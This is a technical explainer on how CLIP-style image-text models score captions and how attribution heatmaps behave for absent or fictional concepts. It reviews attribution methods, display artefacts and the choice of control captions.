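# Testing vision-language heatmaps and similarity scores with captions for absent or fictional concepts

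## How image-text models score captions and how heatmaps explain the scores

An image-text model is a neural network that measures how well text fits a picture. The best known is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use CLIP and its successors to search photo collections, sort images into categories without extra training, and process pictures for chatbots that discuss them. Because the model returns only a number, researchers often add an attribution method, which assigns each part of the input a share of the output. For images, the result is usually a heatmap, with warm colours over the regions that supposedly mattered.

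Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, CLIP will score the captions "a dog", "a tractor" and "a dravnil", an invented word. The standard attribution methods will also draw a heatmap for each caption, and there is no output for "not applicable". The results for "a dog" seem easy to interpret, but the other two are harder. The tractor heatmap might show faint noise, cover the lawn (tractors and grass often appear together in photographs), or highlight the dog. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) describes heatmaps of this last kind, which highlight a dog for the prompt "cat". Someone who saw only the cat heatmap could easily mistake it for evidence of a cat.

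An absent-concept test uses this oddity as a check by comparing the output for a missing concept with the output for a present one. Interpreting the comparison requires some understanding of what goes into the score and what each kind of heatmap computes.

### From a picture and a caption to one number

CLIP has two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a vector, or list of numbers. The image encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the photograph into a grid of square patches (196 in the common ViT-B/16 version) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the same layers and collects information from the whole image. After the last layer, the model projects the class token to an image vector $F_I$. The text encoder splits the caption into tokens,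 which are words or fragments of words, and reduces them in a similar way to a caption vector $F_T$ of the same length. "Dravnil" is not in the vocabulary, but its fragments are, so the encoder can still produce a vector for it.

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$S(F_I,F_T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many applications then use a softmax to turn the scores for a list of captions into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities don't show how high the original scores were. If the list holds only "a tractor" and "a dravnil", one of them must get 50 per cent or more, however low both cosines are. For this reason, "similarity score" here means the cosine before any softmax.

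The vectors get their meaning from training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions, and the single task, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), was to predict which caption goes with which image. At each step the model takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines between the images and the captions. N of these belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. For image i the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

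$$-\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score of image i with caption j, and the learned temperature τ sets how much a small difference in score counts. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. Lowering both pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatches apart, hence "contrastive". The loss depends only on differences between scores: add 0.1 to every cosine in the grid and it stays exactly the same. So nothing in training fixes a value below which a caption counts as false.

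No one labels which patches show the dog either, or which part of the picture each word of "a dog asleep on a lawn" belongs to. The training signal concerns the pair as a whole. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the transformer version, only the class token from the final layer enters the score, not the patch vectors. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) makes a similar point about segmentation, the task of giving every part of an image a class. It notes that CLIP's features for whole images are good, but its training never aimed at a usable two-dimensional map.

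There is still reason to expect some localisation. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) argues that to match a caption about a batter, a swing and an umpire looking on, a model plausibly has to split the scene into parts and link them to single words. The paper's experiments partly support this. Taking patch vectors from a better place in the network, with no region labels, raised the average overlap with hand-drawn regions on the PASCAL Context dataset from 9.0 to 21.7 per cent. CLIP evidently holds some information about where things are, but a map with 21.7 per cent overlap is far from reliable.

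### Four ways to compute a heatmap

The most direct method skips the class token and compares the caption with every patch. If $f_i$ is the vector of patch i in the space that images and captions share, the patch-text similarity map is

$$M_i=\cos(f_i,F_T)$$

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) arranges these values in a grid, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and applies min-max normalisation. This sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so the map has a hottest point whatever the caption.

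Choosing where to take $f_i$ from is difficult. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's ordinary patch vectors give higher values on the background than on the object, and *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reports the same reversal. MaskCLIP, the method of *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, drops the part of the last layer that mixes patches and keeps only the "value" path, which is each patch's own contribution. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still uses this fix as a reference configuration.

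Zhao and colleagues object to the whole approach because the calculation only runs forward, so a patch can lie close to the caption without having influenced the score. For example, a patch of lawn might lie near "a tractor" in the vector space even though removing the patch would not change the tractor score.

Gradient-based methods start from the score and work backwards. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if some internal value changed slightly. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for image classifiers, takes the activation maps $A^k$ of a late layer, one coarse grid over the image for each channel k. It averages the gradient over each grid and uses the averages as weights:

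$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Z is the number of grid positions. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only regions with a positive influence on the score remain. S is the class score in a classifier and the cosine similarity in CLIP.

Transformers cause trouble here, because the final patch vectors have no effect on the score and therefore no gradient. To run Grad-CAM at all, Zhao and colleagues had to go one layer back. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, looks inside the last attention layer, where the class token collects a weighted sum of patch values $v_i$. The heat at patch i is

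$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

where $o_c$ is channel c of that weighted sum and $\lambda_i$ stands for how strongly the class token attends to patch i. The model's real attention weights turned out to be extremely sparse, with a few patches taking nearly everything, so Zhao and colleagues substituted a "loosened" version: the underlying match values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maps are more readable for it. Still, the loosened weights are not the ones the model used, which makes the finished map an approximation and no longer an exact breakdown of anything.

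Masking methods hide parts of the picture and record what happens to the score. The version by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needs no access to the network's interior:

1. Draw a coarse random grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.
2. Multiply the image by this mask and compute the score.
3. Repeat N times, then average the masks, weighting each by the score it produced.

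For pixel x, with masks $M_n$ and image I, that comes to

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}S(I\odot M_n)\,M_n(x)$$

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the random masks with the network's own activation maps. It multiplies the image by each map in turn and derives the map's weight from the resulting change in score relative to a baseline image. The heatmap is a weighted sum of the maps, as in Grad-CAM, but the weights don't require gradients. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) applies this method to CLIP, using the cosine similarity between the image and the text prompt as the score.

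RISE is harder to adapt. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, applied it to distances between vectors and found that the distances for different masked versions of an image typically differed by less than 0.0001. This made the weights practically equal, and averaging the masks with equal weights gives the same heatmap for every caption. Meijer and Bos therefore rank the masks by distance, keep the top and bottom tenth, and subtract one group from the other. The near-equal weights may also be why RISE did worst of all the methods on CLIP in the visual comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

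Heatmaps also depend on settings such as how much of the image the masks leave visible. For a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", Meijer and Bos found that the heatmap highlighted the wheels when 1 to 10 per cent of the image was visible, and the car body at 20 to 90 per cent. Neither map is necessarily wrong, because a lone wheel and a nearly complete car are different inputs, and the score may well depend on different things in each.

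All the maps so far give a patch one number for the whole caption. If the caption is "a dog beside a tractor", such a map cannot separate the warmth due to "dog" from the warmth due to "tractor". Second-order methods attribute the score to pairs, each made of an image region and a word. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that CLIP requires this, since the cosine multiplies image features by text features and every term in the score is such a product. They pick two uninformative references, a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$, and move in small steps from each reference to the real image a and caption b. Averaging the encoders' derivatives along the way gives two matrices, $J^a$ and $J^b$, and the share of a feature pair (i, j) is

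$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j$$

Summing over the internal dimensions gives one number for each pair of patch and token. Apart from numerical error, these numbers add up to $S(a,b)-S(r_a,b)-S(a,r_b)+S(r_a,r_b)$, which roughly equals the score $S(a,b)$ only if the three terms with references are close to zero. This is worth checking when the caption names an absent concept. If a black image scores nearly as high with "a tractor" as the dog photograph does, most of the tractor score does not depend on what the photograph shows.

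Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, get to pairs by masking. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words at the same time and fits a simple sum to the scores that result:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{\{i,j\}}$$

Here M is the set of patches and words left visible, $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the share of a single patch or word, and $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the share of a pair. The computation grows quickly with input size, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens make 25,425 pairs. For large inputs, Baniecki and colleagues therefore keep only the 72 most important tokens, or only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a word. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same sum to a biomedical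 model related to CLIP.

### Grounded models and faithful heatmaps

Given a photograph and the caption "a tractor", there are three separate questions: whether the photograph contains a tractor, whether CLIP's score for the caption depends on evidence of one, and whether the heatmap correctly shows what the score depended on. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. We can answer the first by looking at the photograph. The second is about the model, which is grounded if its output depends on image evidence for the named concept and not only on context or the caption's wording. The third is about the heatmap, which is faithful if it correctly shows what the output depended on, whether or not the model was right.

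If a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful heatmap will highlight the grass and reveal that the model is not grounded. A heatmap that highlights the cow would look better but misrepresent how the model works. Petsiuk and colleagues use cases like this to argue against grading heatmaps by their overlap with boxes that people drew around objects, because such grading penalises heatmaps that correctly show what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, distinguishes it from faithfulness, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Models also rely on the wrong cues in practice. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that models trained without labels, including those that underlie many current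 systems, are widely "right for the wrong reasons".

A heatmap can also be faithful when the object is absent from the image. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier, ResNet50, also predicted a cow. The cow heatmap highlighted the one black sheep. If the black sheep raised the cow score, the map correctly showed the source of the model's mistake.

Judging whether a heatmap is faithful therefore requires measurements on the model. The usual test removes the highlighted regions and records how far the score falls. *Grad-CAM* includes an early version, which compares its heatmaps with the effect of covering patches one at a time. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 of an older gradient method. The test is also flawed because a partly erased photograph is an unnatural input. Petsiuk and colleagues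 give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

When a heatmap for the prompt "cat" highlights a dog, Bilgiç and colleagues call it an explanation hallucination. They formally define this as the average heat for an absent class being at least as high as the average heat for the class actually present. This definition compares two heatmaps without using the score, but the same heatmap can be faithful or wrong depending on what affects the score. If the dog's fur and ears really do raise the score for "cat", a cat map that covers the dog is faithful, and any fault lies with the model (or there is none, since cats also have fur and ears). If the cat score would be just as high with the dog painted out, the map is wrong.

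## Why a missing concept can still produce a heatmap or a high score

A high score or a bright patch for "a tractor" can come from the model, the attribution method, or the final display step, where software turns raw values into percentages and colours. The display step is the easiest place to start because its effects are arithmetic and don't depend on what the model has learned.

### Percentages that must add up to 100

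Suppose the dog photograph has a cosine of 0.16 with "a tractor" and 0.15 with "a dravnil". Before the softmax, CLIP multiplies each cosine by a learned scale (the 1/τ of the training loss), which we can take to be 100. The difference of 0.01 becomes a difference of 1, and the tractor's share is

$$\frac{e^{16}}{e^{16}+e^{15}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73$$

"A dravnil" gets the other 27 per cent. Cosines of 0.36 and 0.35 would give the same percentages. Adding "a dog" to the list, with a cosine of 0.25, reduces the tractor's share to about 0.01 per cent, although its cosine is still 0.16.

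Janelle Shane published examples on the blog AI Weirdness, using an app that rates captions with CLIP. Given a photograph of the Great Sand Dunes and two captions, the app gave "vanilla sugar" 53 per cent and "graham cracker crumbs" 47 per cent. At a scale of 100, the cosines behind that split differ by only about 0.001. Given a plush giraffe and only two lung captions, the app gave "lung with covid" 70 per cent. Shane also erased the sheep from a Scottish landscape, and the share for "sheep" fell from 83 per cent to 6. The remaining 6 per cent is hard to interpret. Something in the hills may still have looked like sheep, or the other captions may not have fitted well enough to receive the full 100 per cent.

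The same effect can get into a heatmap if the attribution method explains the percentage instead of the cosine. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) gives an example from a masking method applied to a picture of a dog and a cat. Whenever a mask leaves the cat visible, "cat" takes some of the 100 per cent, so the dog's share falls and the cat's region gets a low value on the dog map. For CLIP, editing a different caption on the list would change the tractor map, and using the cosine as the score avoids this.

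### Cosines with a high baseline

The softmax doesn't explain every odd percentage. Shane's cat, sitting on a chair with its paws tucked under, got 97 per cent for "a loaf of bread" and 3 per cent for "a cat". The correct caption was on the list, so the error came from CLIP itself, which gave bread a cosine about 0.035 higher at a scale of 100.

Even a correct caption can have a cosine far below 1. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) measured CLIP's cosines on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cosines between images and their correct labels peaked at around 0.25, while those between the same labels and a broad list of mostly unrelated labels averaged around 0.75. A label such as "a cat" was therefore typically much closer to unrelated labels than to pictures of cats.

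A little algebra shows why this matters for absent concepts. Scale all vectors to length 1, and write each caption vector as $t_k=m+d_k$, where m is the average over many captions and $d_k$ is what distinguishes caption k. The score is then

$$F_I\cdot t_k=F_I\cdot m+F_I\cdot d_k$$

and the first term is the same for every caption. If 0.75 is a typical cosine between captions, m has a length of about $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$, and the distinguishing part has a length of only about 0.5. An image that happens to line up well with m will score relatively high with everything, tractors and dravnils included. Goodge and colleagues found signs of this in anomaly detection, where the task is to spot images that belong to none of the expected classes. The anomalies that their test missed were mostly images with a high average similarity to the broad list of labels.

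Some of that 0.75 must come from wording, because Goodge and colleagues put every label into the same sentence, "This is a photo of a …". In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such a template's contribution by leaving out the class name. The unfinished caption "a photo of a" still gets a score, and images that score higher with it also score higher with the full caption for every class. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, Zhang and colleagues sorted the images by this template score into groups of 400. The correlation between a group's template score and its share of correct classifications was 0.9. So the template score partly reflects how well the template suits the image, but it contains no information about tractors, and it still counts towards the score for "a photo of a tractor".

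CLIP's training may explain this high baseline. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that before CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, images and captions form two separate hollow clouds, neither centred on the origin. In each cloud, the average vector is about as long as the typical spread around it, with ratios of 0.94 for images and 1.03 for text. When the researchers moved the image cloud towards the origin or away from it, the training loss on the MS-COCO dataset was close to its lowest at the cloud's original position. They suggest that the offset helps with false negatives, which are pairs that training treats as mismatches even though the caption fits, as can happen when a batch contains several pictures of dogs. Common concepts can sit near the average, where a mismatch adds less to the loss. If this is right, more training of the same kind would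 not remove the baseline.

The baseline is present for any caption. Context can also raise a score, as grass might for "a tractor", but that effect depends on the caption.

### How rescaling hides the size of a response

Heatmap software often discards magnitude too. Here are raw values for four patches of the dog photograph, invented for illustration, under two captions:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
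|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog", raw map | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "a tractor", raw map | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Either caption after min-max normalisation | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The dog response varies ten times as much across the patches, and its peak is nearly twice as high, yet the two finished heatmaps are identical. This always happens when one raw map is a stretched or shifted copy of another. The only exception is a flat map, where every patch has the same value and the formula divides zero by zero, but this rarely occurs with real patch values.

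Min-max normalisation can also hide a real difference. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that some heatmaps contain an exceptionally low minimum, which often causes a large drop in localisation accuracy on those images. Adding a fifth patch with a value of −0.80 to the dog row changes the first four normalised values to 0.91, 0.92, 1 and 0.93, so the dog's patch hardly stands out. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), likewise says that when there is an outlier, everything looks about equally important and the displayed map is no longer faithful to the attribution values.

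Many methods clip negative values to zero before they rescale. Clipping alone is fairly harmless and can even help. If every patch counts against "a tractor", the clipped map is blank, which is a sensible result. But clipping and then rescaling can produce a misleading map. Suppose a gradient-based map has the values −0.04, −0.03, 0.002 and −0.05, which together count against the caption. Clipping leaves 0, 0, 0.002 and 0, and dividing by the maximum gives 0, 0, 1 and 0. The viewer sees one intense spot and no sign of the larger negative values. Clipping changes nothing on a patch-text map like the one in the table, where all the cosines are positive.

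These are faults of the display, and a common colour scale fixes most of them. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* shows the same set of maps twice, once with each map stretched to its own minimum and maximum and once on an absolute scale, where weak maps stay dim. A common scale still needs end points, and De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, take them from example images. For a concept c, they compute raw maps for pictures that contain it and pictures that don't, and summarise the strong responses in each group as an upper bound u and a lower bound ℓ. The displayed value is

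$$\hat M=\frac{\min(\max(M,\ell),u)-\ell}{u-\ell}$$

so that a map whose values all lie below ℓ comes out blank. De Santis and colleagues built this for convolutional networks. They left vision transformers for later, partly because a patch there can carry information from elsewhere in the image. The approach also requires pictures of the concept, which rules out dravnils.

### Thresholds that always find a foreground

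A threshold turns a heatmap into a region by keeping the patches above some value. The common automatic rules choose that value from the map itself, so they mark a region on almost any map. Otsu's method picks the cut that makes the values on each side as uniform as possible. In the table above, it separates the third patch from the rest under both captions because it depends only on the relative spacing of the values. A two-component Gaussian mixture model fits two bell curves to the values, even if the patches don't form two groups, and cuts where the curves cross. A percentile rule keeps a fixed share of the patches.

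Even a fixed threshold of 0.8 always selects at least one point after min-max normalisation, because the highest score in each map becomes 1. Li and colleagues used all points above this threshold as foreground prompts for the Segment Anything Model, which outlines the object at a given point. They evaluated this only for labels that were present. For "a tractor", which is absent, the same procedure would still select at least one point and might well return a neat outline of the dog.

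A marked region need not lie on the main object, however. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) compared heatmaps for a fitting concept and a wrong one in each of several classes. For the indigo bunting, a blue bird, these were a blue-grey body and a red face. The study clipped negative values, kept a top percentage of the 49 patches, and measured their overlap with the bird's outline. Fitting concepts landed on the bird and wrong ones had almost no overlap with it, so the maps evidently depended on the concept. But a map with almost no overlap can still mark patches elsewhere. If the rule keeps the top 20 per cent, for instance, about ten patches count as "red face" wherever they are.

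Thresholding also makes one recent result harder to interpret. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) introduced TCLIP, which draws a separate heatmap for each word in a caption. TCLIP takes each text token's vector from the last layer of the text encoder, projects it into the shared space, and computes its cosine similarity with every image patch. It repeats this for 25 shifted versions of the image, realigns the maps, and averages them without the extreme values. It then fits a two-component mixture model to set a threshold and lowers every value below it to the map's minimum.

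For the caption "a woman with her dog and cat", the word "with" produced a focused heatmap that bridged the woman and her pets. Khan and Lee cite this as part of their evidence that TCLIP can break down a complex caption, including its abstract relational words. They may be right that "with" picks out the relation, but the map's focus is weak evidence for it because the last step would sharpen almost any map. The map's location also has simpler explanations. CLIP's text encoder passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "with" already contains some information about "a woman". Function words can also score highly for similarity to pictures in general. Li and colleagues, who ranked caption tokens by their similarity to the image, found high scores for "in", "of" and the full stop, which they considered redundant.

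One could decide between these readings by replacing "with" with "of" or "dravnil" and comparing the raw maps. Khan and Lee report no such control. They do show different maps for "left" and "right" and for different colours, so the text does affect the map. The method also does well with objects that are present. The hottest point fell inside the object's outline in 77.5 per cent of cases on the ImageNet-S dataset, against 57.5 per cent for the method of Li and colleagues. But neither result is direct evidence about "with", which has no outline to compare against.

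### Methods that ignore the caption

Some attribution methods produce a heatmap for a missing concept simply because the caption never enters the calculation. The best known is attention rollout, which tracks how information moves between patches on its way to the class token. Let $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer ℓ, whose entries give the share of information that each token takes from each other token. Rollout mixes this equally with the identity matrix I, to allow for what each token keeps of its own vector, and multiplies through the layers:

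$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R^{(\ell)}=\hat A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

In rollout, the heatmap is the class token's row of the final matrix. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that this heatmap is the same whichever class the model scores highest. In *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), rollout was tested on photographs that each contained two labelled objects, and it gave the same map for both labels. According to Zhao and colleagues, many variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, also produce maps that do not depend on the class.

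CLIP's image encoder processes the image without the caption, so rollout produces identical maps for "a dog", "a tractor" and "a dravnil". This is a limitation of the attribution method, and the model may still distinguish the three captions well. Rollout can give a rough idea of where the image encoder gathers information, but labelling its map with a caption wrongly implies that the map depends on the caption. Because its mask weights are almost equal, RISE can also produce nearly the same map for different captions.

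### The default map

Each value in a patch-text similarity map changes with the caption, but CLIP's maps for different captions often share the same bright spots. In *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of these spots by removing the caption.

Li and colleagues first considered two ordinary explanations, that the model was making a wrong prediction or that it was responding to related context, as when a lake lights up for "boat". In both cases the spots should move when the label changes, but they stayed much the same across labels. The spots also remained when the researchers computed a map for an empty string, which the text encoder receives as only a start marker and an end marker. This is the clearest evidence for a default map, a pattern that the model and method produce largely regardless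 of the caption.

To go beyond single pictures, Li and colleagues used the PASCAL Context dataset, which has 59 labelled classes of objects and backgrounds. For labels present in an image, they measured the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences at each position) from each label's map to the empty-string map and, for comparison, to an all-zero map. They published the distances as a bar chart without exact values and concluded that CLIP's maps are closely related to the empty-string pattern.

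An all-zero map is a weak baseline. If the distances are between min-max normalised maps, even unrelated maps could be closer to each other than to the zero map. Two maps of random noise with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 differ by 1/3 per position on average, while each differs from the zero map by 1/2. A better reference would be the empty-string map of another photograph. The visual comparison is more convincing than the bars because it shows the spots in the same places. Zhang and colleagues also report a similar effect with the unfinished caption "a photo of a", which drew CLIP's attention to irrelevant regions. The bias persisted after they added the class name.

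Li and colleagues attribute the default map to "redundant features". They argue that CLIP has learned countless concepts and that only a few of its features are relevant to any one of them. The rest are inactive for that concept but still take up much of the feature space, and they show up in the similarity map as noise. In their account, all the features are redundant when the caption is an empty string. The experiment supports the idea that something common to all captions contributes to the maps, but it doesn't show that the common part consists of features for other concepts.

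Later work has mostly looked for the cause in the image encoder, and several candidates have come up:

- Lan, Chen and colleagues, in *ClearCLIP*, identify the residual connections as the main source of noise. These are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.
- *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2024) blames a few anomalous patches, which hold little information about their own location and draw too much attention from the other patches. The proposed repair replaces them with values interpolated from their neighbours.
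- *ReCLIP++* (2024) separates a preference for certain classes from a preference for certain positions in the image, and subtracts both from the map.

Later papers add to the evidence for anomalous patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced outlier patches, whose vectors are unusually long, across 1,000 images and found that fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. Suppressing or changing those neurons' activity moved the outliers to other positions. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports that OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, has a distinct group of such patches and clear visual artefacts, while DINOv2-B, a model trained on images alone, has neither. These findings don't involve captions, which is consistent with a heatmap pattern that remains when the caption is an empty string. However, cosine similarity ignores vector length,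 so long vectors could create bright spots only if they also pointed in an unusual direction or affected their neighbours through attention.

These explanations are less at odds than they look. For a patch vector $f_i$ of length 1, the earlier split of the caption vector gives

$$f_i\cdot t_k=f_i\cdot m+f_i\cdot d_k$$

The first term is a map that every caption shares. It is strong if captions have much in common, as Goodge and colleagues and Levi and Gilboa found on the text side. It is uneven if some patches align with m better than others, which anomalous patches or position effects could cause on the image side. A default map must be both strong and uneven. "Redundant features" may be another name for the first term, although none of these studies measured how much of the empty-string map each cause accounts for.

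### Subtracting the default map

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose follows from the same idea. For N captions they compute a weighted average of all the maps and subtract it from each one:

$$S_{ik}=f_i\cdot t_k-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,(f_i\cdot t_j)$$

The weights $w_j$ come from a softmax over the captions' scores for the whole image, which is meant to make obvious classes count for more. In practice the weights are nearly equal, because the softmax uses a scale of only 2. A caption whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets a weight about 1.22 times as large. If there is only one caption, there is nothing to average, so Li and colleagues subtract the empty-string map instead.

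They tested the subtraction separately from their other change, which rebuilds the attention layers so that patches draw on similar patches. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context. Contrast is the average heat on the object minus the average heat on the background. Overlap compares the heatmap with the hand-drawn region. The last column measures how well the scores pick out all the labels that apply to an image.

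| Version | Contrast (%) | Overlap (%) | Multi-label precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 | 47.09 |
| Subtraction only | −18.20 | 15.86 | 52.61 |
| Rebuilt attention only | 31.15 | 43.47 | 47.09 |
| Both | 34.32 | 46.28 | 52.61 |

Subtracting the shared pattern on its own did not improve the heatmaps, and it made their contrast slightly worse. After the attention was repaired, the subtraction added about 3 points. By these measures, then, the shared pattern accounts for only a small part of what is wrong with CLIP's maps. Most of the problem is that the original patch vectors favour the background. The gain in multi-label precision is more relevant to absent concepts. Subtracting the same amount from every caption's score cannot change the captions' order within an image, as Li and colleagues note, but it makes scores more comparable between images and reduces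 false alarms, as one would expect if some images score high with every caption.

The subtraction does not fully solve the problem. Its result depends on which captions are in the list. If they all name animals, the average contains real evidence of an animal, and the subtraction removes that evidence from each map. Li and colleagues also apply min-max normalisation again at the end. If the subtraction works perfectly for "a tractor" and leaves only the remainders −0.002, 0.001, 0.000 and 0.003, the finished heatmap will show 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, and a viewer will still see a strong hot spot.

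*The Power of One* (2025) avoids this by using the overall score to scale the heatmap. It uses models in which text and image exchange information through attention. Attention weights, like softmax percentages, always add up to 100%, even when the concept is absent. Many of these models also have an extra output that estimates the probability that a caption matches the image. Multiplying each attention map by this probability dims the noise for absent classes and keeps the maps for present ones. This works only if the estimate is accurate. If a model gives "a tractor" a high probability for an image without one, the tractor heatmap stays at nearly full strength.

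## Choosing a caption for a concept that is not there

An absent-concept test needs a control caption, which names something known to be missing from the image. Li and colleagues used an empty string to see what CLIP's heatmaps look like without any words. An empty string cannot show whether grass alone raises the score for "a tractor", so questions like this need other captions. No standard benchmark of fictional or invented captions seems to exist, so most of the evidence about them comes from research with other aims.

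The table lists the main options, with examples for the photograph of a dog on a lawn.

| Control caption | Example | What it tests | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | start and end markers only | What the model and method produce without words | Unlike any normal caption in length and form |
| Random characters | "xq7 vkpt" | Whether any text at all gives the same result | Odd fragments, which may happen to lie near a real word |
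| Invented word | "a dravnil" | Whether a well-formed caption without an established meaning gets a response | Familiar fragments, and associations of sound or spelling |
| Fictional concept | "a unicorn" | Whether shared features, such as four legs, are enough for a response | The model may know the concept, and the image may show it |
| Unrelated real object | "a submarine" | Whether a familiar word gets a response in a scene that doesn't suit it | An easy test, which a model can pass while relying on context |
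| Object that usually occurs in such a scene | "a tractor" | Whether context alone produces a response | The object may be in the picture, small or half hidden |
| Hard negative caption | "a cat asleep on a lawn" | Whether the response depends on the one element that changed | The rest of the caption is still true |

Comparing two controls can be more informative than using either alone. If "a tractor" scores well above "a submarine" on many lawns that contain neither, the grass is a likely reason. If both score about the same as "a dravnil", the grass is probably not raising the score for "a tractor".

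A hard negative caption requires more care because part of it is true. "A cat asleep on a lawn" is false, but the lawn is there and something is asleep on it, so a fairly high score and a heatmap that covers the grass are reasonable. Only the response to "cat" is in question. A heatmap for the whole caption can't isolate that response, but methods that attribute the score to pairs of regions and words may be able to.

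### Fictional concepts can be familiar and visible

Whether a caption is a safe control depends on what the image shows and what the model has learned, even if the concept is fictional. CLIP has very likely learned what unicorns look like, because people have put many captioned pictures of them online. A photograph can also show a toy unicorn or a mural of one. Even in a photograph of an ordinary white horse, a strong heatmap for "a unicorn" may be faithful, since the horse matches a unicorn in everything but the horn.

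Ingres's painting *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (1808) illustrates the problem. Schneider included it in an online survey of how well CLIP heatmaps match human judgement. The survey used seven artworks, each with two target words, and 33 participants, most of whom had only basic knowledge of art history. For each word, they marked the relevant regions with a mouse and then ranked heatmaps from seven attribution methods by how well these matched. Schneider filled in missing ranks statistically and measured agreement with Kendall's W:

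$$W=\frac{12\,Q}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m people rank n heatmaps, and Q is the sum of the squared differences between each heatmap's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if everyone ranks the heatmaps in the same order and 0 if all the rank totals are equal. W was 0.83 for "flower" in a Monet, 0.71 for "snake" in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, and 0.62 for "left foot" in the Ingres. It was low for "Sphinx", which Schneider attributes to the concept's ambiguity.

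The Sphinx is fictional but visible in the painting, so "Sphinx" would be a poor control caption there. The low agreement doesn't show that CLIP failed to locate the Sphinx, because W measures whether people agree on the order of the heatmaps. They could disagree just as much whether the seven heatmaps were all good or all bad.

Heatmaps can also miss a concept that is in the image. Antonello da Messina's *Calvary* (1475) has a thief on each side of Christ, yet the heatmaps for "thief" were weak and inconsistent. Score-CAM and its faster variant gScoreCAM faintly marked both men, while LeGrad, a gradient-based method, marked only the feet of the thief on the right. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no concept of "thief" that transfers to such scenes. Crucifixions are uncommon in its training data, and the word covers people as different as masked burglars and these two men.

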